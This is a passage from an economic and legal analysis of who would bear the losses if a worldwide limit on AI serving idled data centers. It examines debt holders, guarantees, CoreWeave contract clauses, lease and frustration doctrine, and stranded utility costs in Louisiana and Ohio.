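Google supports the rent on terms that vary by site. Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the $3.2 billion of debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

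Google is probably a more useful guarantor than Broadcom under a serving limit. It earns most of its money elsewhere, and it can put its own TPUs in the building if it has permits to run them or wants them for training. But its support at Lake Mariner takes effect only when each lease begins, so until then the lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish construction. That may help explain why they charge 7.75%, more than the 6.58% on the Hyperion bonds, although the deals differ in other ways.

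Anthropic's payments support both the Broadcom deal and the seemingly separate Google deal. If Anthropic could no longer pay for its computing, Fluidstack might lose the income it needs for rent, and the chip vehicle might lose its income at the same time. An investor with $100 million in each deal would have $200 million dependent on the same customer, with some protection from two different guarantors.

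### Who ultimately holds the debt?

Chicago Booth divides AI-related debt into five main types and traces the likely holders:

| Type of debt | Approximate amount | Typical holders |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' unsecured bonds | $520 billion | Bond funds, insurers and pension funds |
| Project and data-center loans | $250 billion | Banks and other institutions |
| Private credit | $200 billion | Investment funds with money from pension plans, endowments and insurers |
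| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | Insurers and pension funds, often in the senior tranches |
| Loans against chips and similar assets | $35 billion | Private-credit funds and other specialist lenders |

Private credit means loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. The $200 billion is an estimate because many of these loans are not publicly disclosed. The table leaves out the hyperscalers' future lease payments, which are a separate and larger obligation.

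The risk has spread widely among lenders, including a pension manager and a mutual fund. A group including Blackstone, Magnetar, Carlyle and CDPQ, which manages pension money in Quebec, lent CoreWeave $7.5 billion. The Fidelity Convertible Securities Fund, a mutual fund open to ordinary savers, had about 1.6% of its portfolio in CoreWeave bonds in August 2026.

The holders of this debt can also change quickly. The bond manager Pimco bought nearly $18 billion of the Hyperion bonds, whose price soon rose from 100 to 110. In April 2026, it put another $10 billion into debt for an Oracle data center. According to Schmedders, Pimco had cut both positions by about half by late October, so other investors now bear that part of the risk.

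Index funds copy a market index, so their investors may hold AI companies without having chosen them. The Hyperion bonds are not in Bloomberg's main US bond indices, because they were sold privately and only certain institutions could buy them. Ordinary bond index funds are more likely to hold the hyperscalers' own bonds, which are much safer. Index investors are more exposed through stock funds, where hyperscalers have a heavy weight. A hyperscaler's shareholders take losses before its lenders do, so a retirement saver with a stock index fund could lose more from a limit than one whose pension plan holds Meta's bonds.

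### Lenders were already more cautious by autumn 2026

A limit would come after borrowing had already become harder for AI companies. In September, Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that, among highly rated bonds, demand was strong for those from banks and industrial companies, but buyers were cautious about AI-related ones. By early November, MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) found that AI borrowers had to pay higher rates to attract enough buyers.

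QTS, a data-center operator owned by Blackstone, sought to borrow about $800 million but settled for $300 million. Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026) gives two reasons. Some investors thought the interest rate was too low, and others already held a lot of QTS debt. QTS could have paid a higher rate but preferred a smaller loan, so the dispute was over price rather than whether to lend.

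Neoclouds had less choice. CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being, according to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026). The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026) reports that some neoclouds shelved bond sales and that lenders demanded tougher terms even where a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment. Those terms are some evidence that lenders had begun to doubt the guarantees, or at least thought they already had too many from the same few companies.

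If cautious lenders finance fewer projects in 2026, a limit in 2027 would strand less capital, but companies would also find it harder to refinance old loans. A company that can't refinance $5 billion of debt due next year can fail even if its data centers are still worth $6 billion, because it may not find a buyer before the debt is due.

Advait Arun used to worry about many data-center loans falling due together, but he now thinks long-term bonds such as Hyperion's have reduced the problem, according to PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026). He still sees danger in relying on a few tenants and in using long-term debt to pay for assets that quickly lose value.

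### Could the losses cause a financial crisis?

Schmedders thinks AI debt could turn a fall in technology stocks into a wider credit crisis. Meta shares, Hyperion bonds and a stake in the El Paso campus all depend on Meta, though investors who own all three may think of them as separate investments. When S&P changed its outlook for Meta in October, it did the same for the vehicles that finance both campuses. Even if no company defaults, cuts to hyperscalers' spending plans may lead investors to mark down many assets at once, and lenders may then refuse to refinance sound projects along with weak ones. In November 2026, the European Central Bank similarly warned about AI debt tying parts of the financial system together.

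A serving limit would make this shared risk worse. In an ordinary downturn, some developers do better than others, and a failed company's chips can go to a stronger rival. A worldwide limit would reduce permitted serving for the whole industry on the same day. Suppliers might also withdraw support from each other. PIMCO notes that companies selling AI infrastructure increasingly help finance their own customers, which doesn't guarantee that anyone will ultimately want the computing.

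Chicago Booth's stress test estimates that in a severe fall in confidence, AI-linked shares could lose $10–14 trillion, but lenders would lose only about $60–140 billion. Most of the first losses would fall on private-credit funds and similar vehicles, and through them on pension plans, endowments, insurers owned by private-equity firms and some private investors. Banks have lent a great deal, but mostly in senior positions, which are repaid first. Many of the funds don't depend on short-term borrowing, so they wouldn't have to sell assets within days, as some institutions did in 2008. Losses could instead emerge over years as refinancings fail and valuations fall.

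That test does not model a worldwide limit, which could lead to more defaults and lower resale prices. The four types of debt other than hyperscalers' own bonds total $545 billion. If a fifth of that debt defaulted and lenders recovered 40%, they would lose $65 billion. If half defaulted and they recovered 20%, they would lose $218 billion, well above the top of Chicago Booth's range. The default rates are guesses, and guarantees from Meta, Google and Broadcom would shift part of the loss to those companies. Even the higher figure is modest compared with what shareholders could lose from a fall in share prices.

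The case against a crisis depends on those guarantors staying solvent. It is convincing for Google and Meta as long as their advertising businesses stay profitable, but less convincing for Broadcom if it guarantees many more chip deals. Banks' exposure is also uncertain because they lend to private-credit funds as well as to data centers, so the funds' losses could spread to the banks. Van Nieuwerburgh considers it premature to call the sector a systemic risk, but finds that complicated ownership makes the exposures hard to trace.

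On this evidence, a limit would probably be very costly for shareholders, neoclouds and junior lenders without causing a banking crisis by itself. The risk of a crisis would be considerably higher if the limit took effect during a recession, covered ad ranking, or allowed the largest tenants to stop paying rent.

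## Could customers stop paying under their contracts?

When a serving limit idles rented chips, the AI developer bears the loss if it has to keep paying for them. If the developer can lawfully stop paying, the cloud company bears the loss and may struggle to pay its landlord and lenders.

*Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a paper from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, puts OpenAI's commitments at $300 billion to Oracle, $38 billion to Amazon and $22 billion to CoreWeave. These commitments work much like take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays for agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. Quinn Emanuel expects disputes over such contracts to be among the earliest and most costly in the industry. The firm earns fees from disputes, but the defenses it expects customers to try are familiar ones, including late delivery, poor service, force majeure, frustration and impracticability.

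### Who is the law addressed to?

In a contract for computing capacity, the cloud company must supply working machines and the customer must pay for them. If a law let OpenAI use only 60% of the chips it rents from CoreWeave, CoreWeave could still keep every machine running and OpenAI could still pay. The contract would become a bad bargain for OpenAI, but courts rarely release a company from a contract for that reason.

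If a regulator instead orders CoreWeave to switch off 40% of the machines, CoreWeave can no longer lawfully supply them. Meters like those Aguirre proposes could have the same effect. Two limits that idle the same number of chips can therefore leave the loss with different companies.

### Force majeure in CoreWeave's customer agreements

A force majeure clause excuses a company that can't perform because of certain events outside its control, such as a war or a flood. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025 under New York law, lists "government actions or restrictions" among those events. But under the clause, OpenAI stops owing fees only for services that CoreWeave fails to provide.

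The same applies if CoreWeave suspends the service to obey a regulator's binding demand, unless OpenAI's own breach was the only cause. If OpenAI served more users than the law allowed and a regulator made CoreWeave cut it off, OpenAI would probably still owe the fees.

Once a force majeure failure has lasted 30 consecutive days, OpenAI may cancel the whole affected order and recover prepaid fees. If one order covered 1 GW and a regulator shut down 400 MW, OpenAI might be able to give up the other 600 MW too. It would have little reason to cancel if scarcity had made that capacity more valuable, but the right to cancel would help it bargain if demand were weak.

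CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from December 2023, is less favorable to the customer. Its force majeure clause, which includes acts of government, protects only CoreWeave. Meta apparently has to keep paying until an interruption has lasted for a set period, the length of which CoreWeave redacted in the public copy. If Meta refused to pay and CoreWeave ended the agreement, Meta would owe all the remaining fees, less whatever CoreWeave earned by selling or transferring the servers, which might not be much under a worldwide limit. Meta ordered roughly another $21 billion of computing under this agreement in March 2026.

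In both cases, confidential order forms take priority over the main agreement and could change these terms. New York courts read force majeure clauses narrowly, as the state's highest court did in *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987). OpenAI's clause arguably covers only unforeseeable government restrictions, so a customer that signs a similar contract while governments are negotiating a limit would have a weaker case for invoking its clause.

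These terms also affect how reliable CoreWeave's backlog is. The backlog includes committed contracts, subject to CoreWeave delivering the service and keeping it available (CoreWeave, 2026). An order to shut down machines would reduce the backlog, but a limit on how customers may use them would not, as long as the customers could pay.

### New laws and data-center leases

A change-in-law clause sets out what happens if a new law affects the contract. It might raise the price to cover a new tax, require the parties to renegotiate, or let one of them end the contract. Neither of these CoreWeave agreements has a separate change-in-law clause in its main text, but a contract can assign the risk of a new law without one.

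For example, CoreWeave leases a 150-megawatt building from a subsidiary of the data-center developer Applied Digital (*Form 8-K/A*, 2025). The rent depends on how much power CoreWeave has contracted for, even if it uses less. CoreWeave must pay "without any abatement, offset or deduction whatsoever" unless the lease specifically provides otherwise. It must also make sure, at its own expense, that its use of the building complies with the law. If a new law let CoreWeave run only 90 of the 150 megawatts, it would still owe rent on all 150, although its electricity bill would fall.

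CoreWeave may leave early, but only if it pays 100% of the remaining base rent. It gets relief if a fire damages the building or the government takes the property by eminent domain. After a partial taking, the rent falls in proportion to the lost space. An order to leave chips idle would probably not count, because CoreWeave would still have the building. (Whether the government would owe compensation for such an order is a separate question.)

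The parties considered laws that might restrict data centers, and the landlord promised not to do anything that would lead to a law limiting CoreWeave's use of the building. The published terms don't reduce the rent if such a law passes anyway, though Applied Digital blacked out the definition of force majeure and withheld the schedule on interruptions to essential services.

If OpenAI were renting chips in this building and a regulator shut the chips down, OpenAI could stop paying CoreWeave, but CoreWeave would probably still owe its landlord the same rent. The lease would let CoreWeave use the building for other kinds of computing or bring in other customers, if it could find any.

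### Impracticability, illegality and frustration

If the contract doesn't settle the matter, a customer can turn to general contract law. American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Section 261 releases a party if an event makes its performance impracticable, the party was not at fault, and the contract was made on the basic assumption that the event would not happen. Under section 264, a government regulation or order that makes performance impracticable counts as such an event.

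These rules cover what lawyers traditionally call illegality, and they would protect a cloud company that had to switch off its chips. They would help much less if a customer's only remaining duty was to pay, because payment would still be legal. Financial hardship does not normally excuse a customer from paying, even if paying would bankrupt it.

Section 265, on frustration of purpose, fits the customer's position better. It applies when a party can still perform, but an unexpected event has substantially defeated its main purpose for the contract. The contract can rule out this defense by assigning the risk to the customer, as a take-or-pay clause often does. A developer that could still use 600 of 1,000 megawatts would also struggle to show that its purpose had failed. At a demand elasticity of 1, it might earn as much from the 600 megawatts as it did from all 1,000.

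A similar issue arose during World War II in *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944). A California car dealer had leased a site to sell new cars shortly before the federal government restricted their sale. The state's supreme court held that the dealer still owed rent, partly because the government had restricted the business without ending it. The landlord had also offered to let the dealer use the site for other purposes.

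The wording of a contract can change how much a customer owes. After Illinois banned indoor dining in 2020, a federal bankruptcy court excused part of the rent for Hitz, a Chicago restaurant, because the force majeure clause in its lease covered government orders. Hitz could still use its kitchen, about a quarter of the space, for takeout, so it owed about a quarter of the rent. On that reasoning, a data-center tenant with a similar clause and permission to use 60% of its building might owe 60% of the rent.

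Take-or-pay contracts can include similar relief. In *International Minerals v. Llano* (1985), a mining company cut its natural gas use to comply with new pollution rules. Its contract reduced the minimum payment if the company could not take the gas for reasons beyond its control, and a federal appeals court excused it from paying for the gas it didn't take. A developer whose contract had the same wording would have a good argument for not paying for idle chips.

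English law is less flexible and has no general defense of impracticability. An event frustrates a contract only if it makes performance impossible, illegal or radically different from what the parties agreed. Frustration ends the entire contract, so a court could not use it to cut a developer's bill by 40%.

English courts very rarely apply frustration to leases. In *National Carriers v Panalpina* (1981), a tenant could not use its warehouse for about 20 months of a ten-year lease, and the House of Lords held that it still owed rent. In 2019, the High Court held the European Medicines Agency to its London lease, even though an EU law had moved the agency's seat to Amsterdam after Brexit.

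### Who pays for 400 idle megawatts?

Suppose a developer has agreed to pay a cloud company $10 billion a year for 1 GW of capacity. The cloud company pays $1.5 billion a year in rent, about the same per gigawatt as Meta's first Hyperion leases. It also pays $5.6 billion a year to lenders, who financed 80% of its $28 billion of computing equipment with a five-year loan at 8%. That leaves $2.9 billion for electricity, staff and profit. A new law then cuts the permitted use to 600 MW.

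The table compares three clauses that the developer's contract might contain. All amounts are per year, and the last column does not subtract electricity or staff costs.

| Clause | Developer pays | Part for the idle 400 MW | Cloud company has left after rent and loan payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay, with no relief for new laws | $10 billion | $4 billion | $2.9 billion |
| No fee for capacity that the cloud company may not supply | $6 billion | 0 | −$1.1 billion |
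| The parties split the cost of a new law equally | $8 billion | $2 billion | $0.9 billion |

The idle capacity costs the two companies a combined $4 billion a year in every case. Under the take-or-pay clause, the developer pays the full amount, but it could recover some of the money by training models on the idle chips if the law allowed. Renting the chips to someone else might be harder, since OpenAI, for instance, would need CoreWeave's agreement.

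The no-fee clause helps the developer only if the law stops the cloud company from supplying the machines. If the law restricts only the developer's serving, the cloud company can still offer all 1,000 megawatts and charge for them. If the clause applies, the cloud company has to find money outside this contract to cover its rent and loan payments.

Under the equal split, the cloud company can still pay its landlord and lenders, but it has only $0.9 billion left to run the site. Idle chips use little electricity, so that might be enough, but it would leave little or no profit.

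The landlord is owed $1.5 billion in all three cases. If the cloud company can't pay, the loss passes to its investors, lenders and guarantors in the order described above. A take-or-pay clause also helps only if the developer can pay. With 600 MW, the developer would have to earn two-thirds more from each megawatt to cover its bill as easily as before.

### Lenders, unfinished buildings and chip orders

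Before they commit money, lenders assess the tenant's termination rights and the division of costs and risks, among other things (Messina, Moniri and colleagues, *Hyperscaler Data Centers*, 2025). BCLP's *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026) warns that a long contract does not make up for weak termination rights, and argues that lenders need the right to step in and take over important contracts. In one loan deal, CoreWeave assigned part of an earlier OpenAI agreement to a borrower, which tied the loan closely to OpenAI's payments.

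Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that tenants' more aggressive termination rights have given way to more balanced terms, because contracts now have to satisfy lenders. Some people in the market also think developers that already have electricity available have more bargaining power than their hyperscaler tenants. The paper gives no figures, but if it is right, newer contracts will leave tenants with more of the loss than older ones.

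Landlords and their lenders are more exposed before a building opens. Cleary Gottlieb warns that delays can give a tenant the right to cancel and can jeopardize a hyperscaler's backstop. According to Quinn Emanuel, Fluidstack may cancel its lease at TeraWulf's site if construction finishes more than 180 days late, and Google's backstop would then never begin. Government action could already delay some projects by more than that, since New York paused environmental permits for hyperscale data centers in July 2026 for up to a year. A ceiling on electric power could hold up unfinished projects for much longer.

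Google's backstop might also not cover rent that a court had excused. According to TeraWulf, the backstop applies if Fluidstack misses a payment or becomes insolvent. Not paying rent it no longer owed might not count as a missed payment.

Companies with chips on order would be in much the same position as tenants. The manufacturer could still deliver the chips, so a serving limit alone would not normally release the buyer from a firm order. Companies publish few of their purchase terms, so it is hard to know how many orders they could cancel.

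A ban on producing or transferring chips would be different because Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, can excuse a seller that government rules prevent from delivering. The buyer would not owe the price of chips that never arrived, but the chipmaker might still have to pay its suppliers for parts.

Nvidia could also face claims under its promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity. Capacity that OpenAI had paid for but could not use would presumably count as sold. If OpenAI cancelled because a regulator had shut the machines down, the capacity would be unsold, but CoreWeave might not be allowed to supply it to Nvidia either.

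## Who would pay for power plants and grid lines built for data centers?

A company that switches off 40% of its chips uses less electricity, but somebody still has to pay for the power plants and grid lines that served those chips. Who pays depends mainly on how the data center gets its power.

Many data centers buy electricity from a regulated utility. The utility builds lines, and in some states power plants, and a state commission lets it recover the cost from all its customers (ratepayers). If a data center uses less electricity, the other customers may have to pay more. A company can instead sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy electricity from a generator. The contract divides any loss between the buyer and the generator's owners. Some companies generate power on their own sites, and whoever owns or financed the generators bears any loss.

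### Nuclear contracts and on-site power

Microsoft has agreed to buy power for 20 years from the Crane nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, which closed in 2019 for economic reasons. Its owner, Constellation (2025), plans to restart the 835-megawatt plant in 2027. Quartr's *Constellation Energy (CEG) Investor Update summary* (2026) reports that Microsoft will take the full output, that the plant should run until at least 2054, and that utility ratepayers pay none of the cost. The contract would end around 2047, so Constellation's shareholders carry the risk for at least the plant's last seven years.

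If a limit left Microsoft with more power than it needed, the company could presumably resell the excess. A plant of this size running 90% of the time produces about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year. At an invented contract price of $100 per megawatt-hour and a market price of $60, Microsoft would lose about $105 million a year by reselling 40% of the output. That is small for a company that spent $45.2 billion on long-lived assets in one quarter.

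The terms of Amazon's contract with the power company Talen are clearer. Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* describes a 17-year deal, signed in June 2025, for up to 1,920 megawatts, mainly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Amazon's minimum purchases rise until 2032. If it buys less than the minimum, it owes Talen

(contract price − market price) × shortfall

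up to a cap, and nothing if the market price is higher. Talen expects up to $1.4 billion a year at full volume, which works out at about $83 per megawatt-hour if deliveries never stop. If Amazon then bought 40% less than a minimum of 1,920 megawatts, it would owe about $89 million a year at a market price of $70, and $224 million at $50.

Talen has not announced the size of the cap. If it were $150 million, Talen's shareholders would bear the other $74 million in the second case. A serving limit would reduce demand from many data centers at once, so market prices could fall far enough for the cap to apply. Amazon can reduce its loss by sending the power to any of its cloud sites in Pennsylvania, including those doing ordinary computing.

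Amazon originally wanted to draw more power directly from Susquehanna without using the public grid. In November 2024, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, rejected a plan to raise this direct supply from 300 to 480 megawatts. Other power companies had warned that large users could avoid grid costs that everyone else would then have to pay. FERC has continued to work on the rules for such sites. *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (National Law Review, 2026) describes its most recent order, issued in June 2026.

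On-site generation protects ratepayers best if the site never needs the grid. But many owners of such sites want a grid connection as backup, so a utility may still build lines for them. The owner of an isolated plant also has nowhere to sell spare power. If gas generation costs $1.4 million per megawatt, about what Entergy first expected to pay in Louisiana, a one-gigawatt plant costs $1.4 billion. Losing 40% of that would mean a loss of $560 million, much less than losing 40% of the value of the chips.

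### A 15-year contract for 30-year gas plants

In August 2025, the Louisiana Public Service Commission approved three gas plants, totaling 2,262 megawatts, to serve Meta's Hyperion campus. The utility, Entergy Louisiana, originally expected them to cost $3.2 billion. Entergy's customer is Laidley, a company created for the project. Laidley signed a 15-year contract with options for three five-year extensions, while Entergy will depreciate the plants over 30 years.

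| Deal | Contract | Expected life of the plant | Years without a committed buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Constellation | 20 years, to about 2047 | To at least 2054 | At least 7 |
| Amazon and Talen | To 2042 | Licenses up for renewal in 2042 and 2044 | Up to 2, more if renewed |
| Meta and Entergy | 15 years | 30 years | 15 |

The gap is longest in Louisiana, the only one of the three places where ratepayers might have to cover it. Entergy says Laidley's minimum monthly charges will cover the plants' yearly cost during the contract. If Entergy writes off $3.2 billion evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion will remain when the contract ends. Recovering that over another 15 years, with an 8% return, would take about $187 million a year.

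Entergy argues that if Laidley leaves, the plants can replace others it would have had to build for its remaining customers. Those customers would break even if the plants saved or earned about $83,000 a year per megawatt after fuel and running costs. News From The States' *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval* reports that Sisung, a commission witness, thought it possible but unlikely that ratepayers would have to pay the remaining costs.

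Ratepayers are also supposed to gain while the contract lasts. Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana breaks ground on new state-of-the-art generation facilities* says that Meta will pay for the infrastructure it needs and save other customers about $650 million over 15 years, partly by contributing to storm repairs. At a discount rate of 8%, those savings are worth about $370 million at the start of the contract if they arrive evenly, and the $1.6 billion of book value left at the end is worth about $500 million. Ratepayers would come out ahead if the plants were then still worth a little over a quarter of their book value. The savings are a forecast by the deal's supporters, but if the forecast is right, the deal could benefit ratepayers despite the 15-year gap.

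Ratepayers would be worse off if Laidley stopped paying early. Meta can leave the campus in 2033, when its first leases end. If the plants had run for four years by then, about $2.8 billion of their cost would remain. Laidley would still have a contract with Entergy and would owe termination payments if it ended the contract, but it might not have the money.

In January, Susan Stevens Miller, a lawyer for two nonprofits that oppose the project, asked the commission to investigate this risk. In *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, Miller (2026) points out that Laidley now belongs to Beignet, the vehicle that sold the Hyperion bonds, and that Beignet's only asset is the campus. Meta guaranteed some of Laidley's obligations to Entergy, but only up to a cap. Meta's much larger residual value guarantee protects Beignet's investors, not Entergy's customers.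 It is also unclear whether Beignet would have to pay its bondholders before Entergy.

The 15-year contract still binds Laidley, so Miller goes too far in arguing that it no longer protects ratepayers at all. A company also doesn't normally escape a guarantee just by selling the subsidiary it guaranteed, though this depends on the guarantee's wording. The motion's request for a legal opinion on whether Entergy could enforce the guarantee against Meta is more convincing.

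In March 2026, Entergy and Meta announced seven more gas plants, which they expect to save other customers $2.65 billion (Shreveport-Bossier Journal, *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement*, 2026). *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the commission plans to vote on December 16, but that opponents have asked a judge to stop it. Catherine Kunkel, an energy consultant who testified for the same nonprofits, disputes how far even the first three plants could replace plants that Entergy would otherwise have had to build. She argues that the extra plants needed for a five-gigawatt campus would be even harder to reuse and would leave Entergy with a large surplus of power. Under a serving limit, other utilities might also have surpluses, which would make Entergy's harder to sell.

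Outsiders can't easily check these forecasts. *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (McEwen, 2026) reports that the commission voted 3–1 in August against making information on Meta's power demand available by subpoena.

### What a 40% cut would cost in Ohio

Ohio deals with the same problem through a tariff, a published set of prices and terms for one class of customer. AEP Ohio owns power lines but buys its default customers' electricity in auctions, so its main risk is building lines that nobody uses. Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff* reports that by 2024 the utility had requests for more than 30 gigawatts of data centers. Central Ohio had about 0.6 gigawatts in operation.

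Under AEP Ohio's tariff, which took effect in July 2025, a new data center of more than 25 megawatts must pay for up to 85% of its contracted capacity, even if it uses less. The contract covers a build-up period of up to four years, followed by another eight years. AEP Ohio issued revised tariff sheets in August 2026, so some details may have changed.

The next table assumes that a data center with a contract for 1,000 megawatts cuts its use to 600. It uses an invented grid charge of $10 a month per kilowatt, or $120 million a year at full use, and leaves out the cost of the electricity itself.

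| Minimum, as a share of contracted capacity | Capacity billed | Data center pays each year | Left for others each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, for AEP Ohio's other large customers in 2026 | 600 MW | $72 million | $48 million |
| 65%, for data centers before the new tariff | 650 MW | $78 million | $42 million |
| 85%, under the new tariff | 850 MW | $102 million | $18 million |
| 100% | 1,000 MW | $120 million | 0 |

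The ordinary 60% minimum in the tariff book of AEP Ohio (2026) gives no protection against a 40% cut in use. The 2025 tariff exempted data centers that already had service or a contract, so the ordinary minimum still applies to them. AEP Ohio expected demand in central Ohio to reach five gigawatts by 2030 under agreements it had already signed. If all of those data centers cut their use by 40% under the ordinary rule, they would leave $240 million a year unpaid, or $160 for each of AEP Ohio's 1.5 million customers. Under the new tariff, the shortfall would be $60 per customer. These are averages, and factories would pay far more than households.

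Leaving the contract early doesn't save much. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* allows a data center to leave only once five years have passed since the build-up period, and charges a fee of 36 months of minimum charges. Three years would then remain on the contract, so the fee in the example is $306 million, the same as the data center would have paid by staying. The data center can also transfer up to a quarter of its capacity, but only to another data center on the same tariff, and few would want it under a worldwide limit.

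A data center that goes bankrupt may not pay the minimum at all, so the tariff requires collateral. A customer must post collateral equal to half of its minimum charges for the whole contract, unless it has a credit rating of at least A−/A3 and cash of more than ten times the collateral. With the slowest build-up the tariff allows, the example's minimum charges total about $1.1 billion, so the collateral is about $550 million. Meta would probably qualify for the exemption, but CoreWeave, rated B+ in February, and Oracle, rated BBB, would not.

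If a limit bankrupted the customer at the start of year five, the customer would owe $816 million for the remaining eight years. If AEP Ohio still held all the collateral, it would cover about two-thirds of that amount. Under the tariff, customers owe the minimum even if they choose to use less. A customer might argue that a serving limit gave it no choice, but the same obstacles apply as for the contract defenses described above.

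Data-center companies opposed the tariff. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others backed a rival plan that would have covered all large electricity users, and their trade group objected to singling out one industry. They have a point, since a steel mill that closes can also leave power lines unused. But few industries have asked for so much capacity so quickly, and few have companies that could all cut their use on the same day because of one law. PUCO (2025), Ohio's utility commission, said the tariff would protect other customers from paying for underused investments.

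### Newer rules in other states and Washington

Georgia has let its largest utility sign contracts of up to 15 years with users of more than 100 megawatts and charge them a minimum bill. Texas requires users of more than 75 megawatts to contribute to the cost of connecting them. The VW Independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Ohio ordered data centers to give 180 days' notice before returning to AEP Ohio's default electricity supply, and that AEP Ohio will buy their power in separate auctions. The Ohio order protects other customers from a sudden increase in demand, but a serving limit would cause demand to fall.

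The Energy Department proposed going further by making large users pay 100% of the cost of the grid upgrades they needed, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. FERC decided that a national rule would take too long, as Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) explains. In June 2026, FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators to fix their rules or defend them.

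In its order to New England's grid operator, FERC suggested a standard contract under which large users would bear the costs and risks of upgrades (Akin Gump, *FERC Launches Section 206 Proceeding Targeting ISO-NE’s Treatment of Large Loads*, 2026). Grid operators had until mid-November to respond (Howland, 2026), so any new rules may still take some time.

Utilities are signing more contracts. By October, AEP Ohio's parent company had contracts with large users for 84 gigawatts, 22% more than before, and one 10.4-gigawatt data center in Ohio accounted for most of the increase (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*).

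If data centers pay for upgrades in advance, they bear the loss from a serving limit rather than passing it on to other electricity customers. The total loss is the same, but companies that have to pay the whole cost may order less capacity in the first place.

### Could lower demand make electricity cheaper?

Large users can reduce other customers' bills by sharing the cost of the grid. PPL, the utility that delivers Talen's power to Amazon, says they already do. Whether a large user reduces those bills depends on how much new equipment it needs.

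Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and serves 8 gigawatts of demand, or $125 per kilowatt. Data centers add 2 gigawatts of demand and $150 million a year in costs, so the average cost falls to $115 and everyone pays less per kilowatt. If the data centers then cut their use by 40% and there is no minimum charge, the average returns to $125. If the new equipment had cost $400 million a year instead, the average would have risen to $140 before the cut and $152 after it. Billing the data centers for at least 85% of their original demand would have limited the average for other customers to $144.

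A fall in demand could also reduce the price of the electricity itself. PJM, the grid operator for Ohio, Pennsylvania and 11 other states, pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26, partly because of expected demand from data centers. For a household that uses 3 kilowatts when demand peaks, the increase is about $264 a year. If a serving limit reversed a quarter of that increase, the household would save $66 a year.

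That is slightly more than the $60 that AEP Ohio's average customer might owe for underused lines, so Ohio households could save money overall, but power plant owners would earn less for the same capacity. Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* reports that critics of the state's demand forecasts think ratepayers are already paying for data centers that may never open. If they are right, a limit could lower bills just by making the forecasts more realistic.

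Louisiana ratepayers gain less from lower market prices because Entergy owns the plants that serve them and earns less from selling spare power when prices are low. The same fall in demand could therefore reduce bills in Ohio and raise them in Louisiana.

### How utilities recovered stranded costs in the 1990s

American utilities faced a similar problem when many states opened their electricity markets to competition. The utilities had built expensive nuclear plants and signed long contracts assuming their customers could not leave, and the new market prices would not cover the cost. Estimates of the shortfall ranged from about $10 billion to $500 billion. The rating agency Moody's put it at $135 billion in 1995, or well over $250 billion in today's money.

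The exposure from data centers seems smaller so far. Van Nieuwerburgh's March count included 36 gigawatts of American data centers under construction. Utilities would spend about $51 billion to build new gas plants for all of them at Entergy's original cost. If the contracts lasted 15 years and the plants lasted 30, about $25 billion of that cost would remain to be recovered when the contracts ended. This estimate leaves out power lines, but it also assumes that no data center uses existing plants or private generators.

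FERC dealt with wholesale customers, such as towns that bought power in bulk, in Order 888 of 1996. The order let a utility charge a customer that left for another supplier

(R − M) × L

where R is the revenue the utility had expected from the customer each year, M is the yearly market value of the power it no longer supplied, and L is the number of years it could reasonably have expected to keep the customer. If R was $100 million, M was $70 million and L was five years, the customer owed $150 million.

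The formula applied only to contracts signed by July 11, 1994. After that date, FERC expected utilities to know that competition was coming and to write any exit charges into their contracts. A government that announced talks on a serving limit could set a similar cutoff, and utilities would then have a strong reason to demand longer contracts and more collateral.

States decided what households and businesses would pay. Many added transition charges to bills, and customers owed the charges even if they switched suppliers. Utilities could sell bonds repaid from those charges. State law protected the charges, so investors accepted low interest rates. At 5% instead of 8%, for example, recovering Entergy's $1.6 billion over 15 years would cost ratepayers $154 million a year instead of $187 million. California's utilities sold about $6 billion of these bonds in 1997, and PECO, a Pennsylvania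 utility, sold $4 billion in 1999.

Economists and lawyers disagreed about whether regulators owed the utilities anything. Sidak and Spulber argued in *Deregulatory Takings and the Regulatory Contract* (1997) that states had in effect made a contract with the utilities, which accepted a duty to serve everyone at regulated prices in return for a promised chance to recover their costs. Critics replied that no one had promised to protect utilities from competition, that shareholders had already earned a return for taking risks, and that full recovery would reward bad investments.

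The argument was never fully resolved, partly because most states compromised. When New Hampshire tried to limit what its largest utility could recover, the company won a court order blocking the plan, and the two sides later settled.

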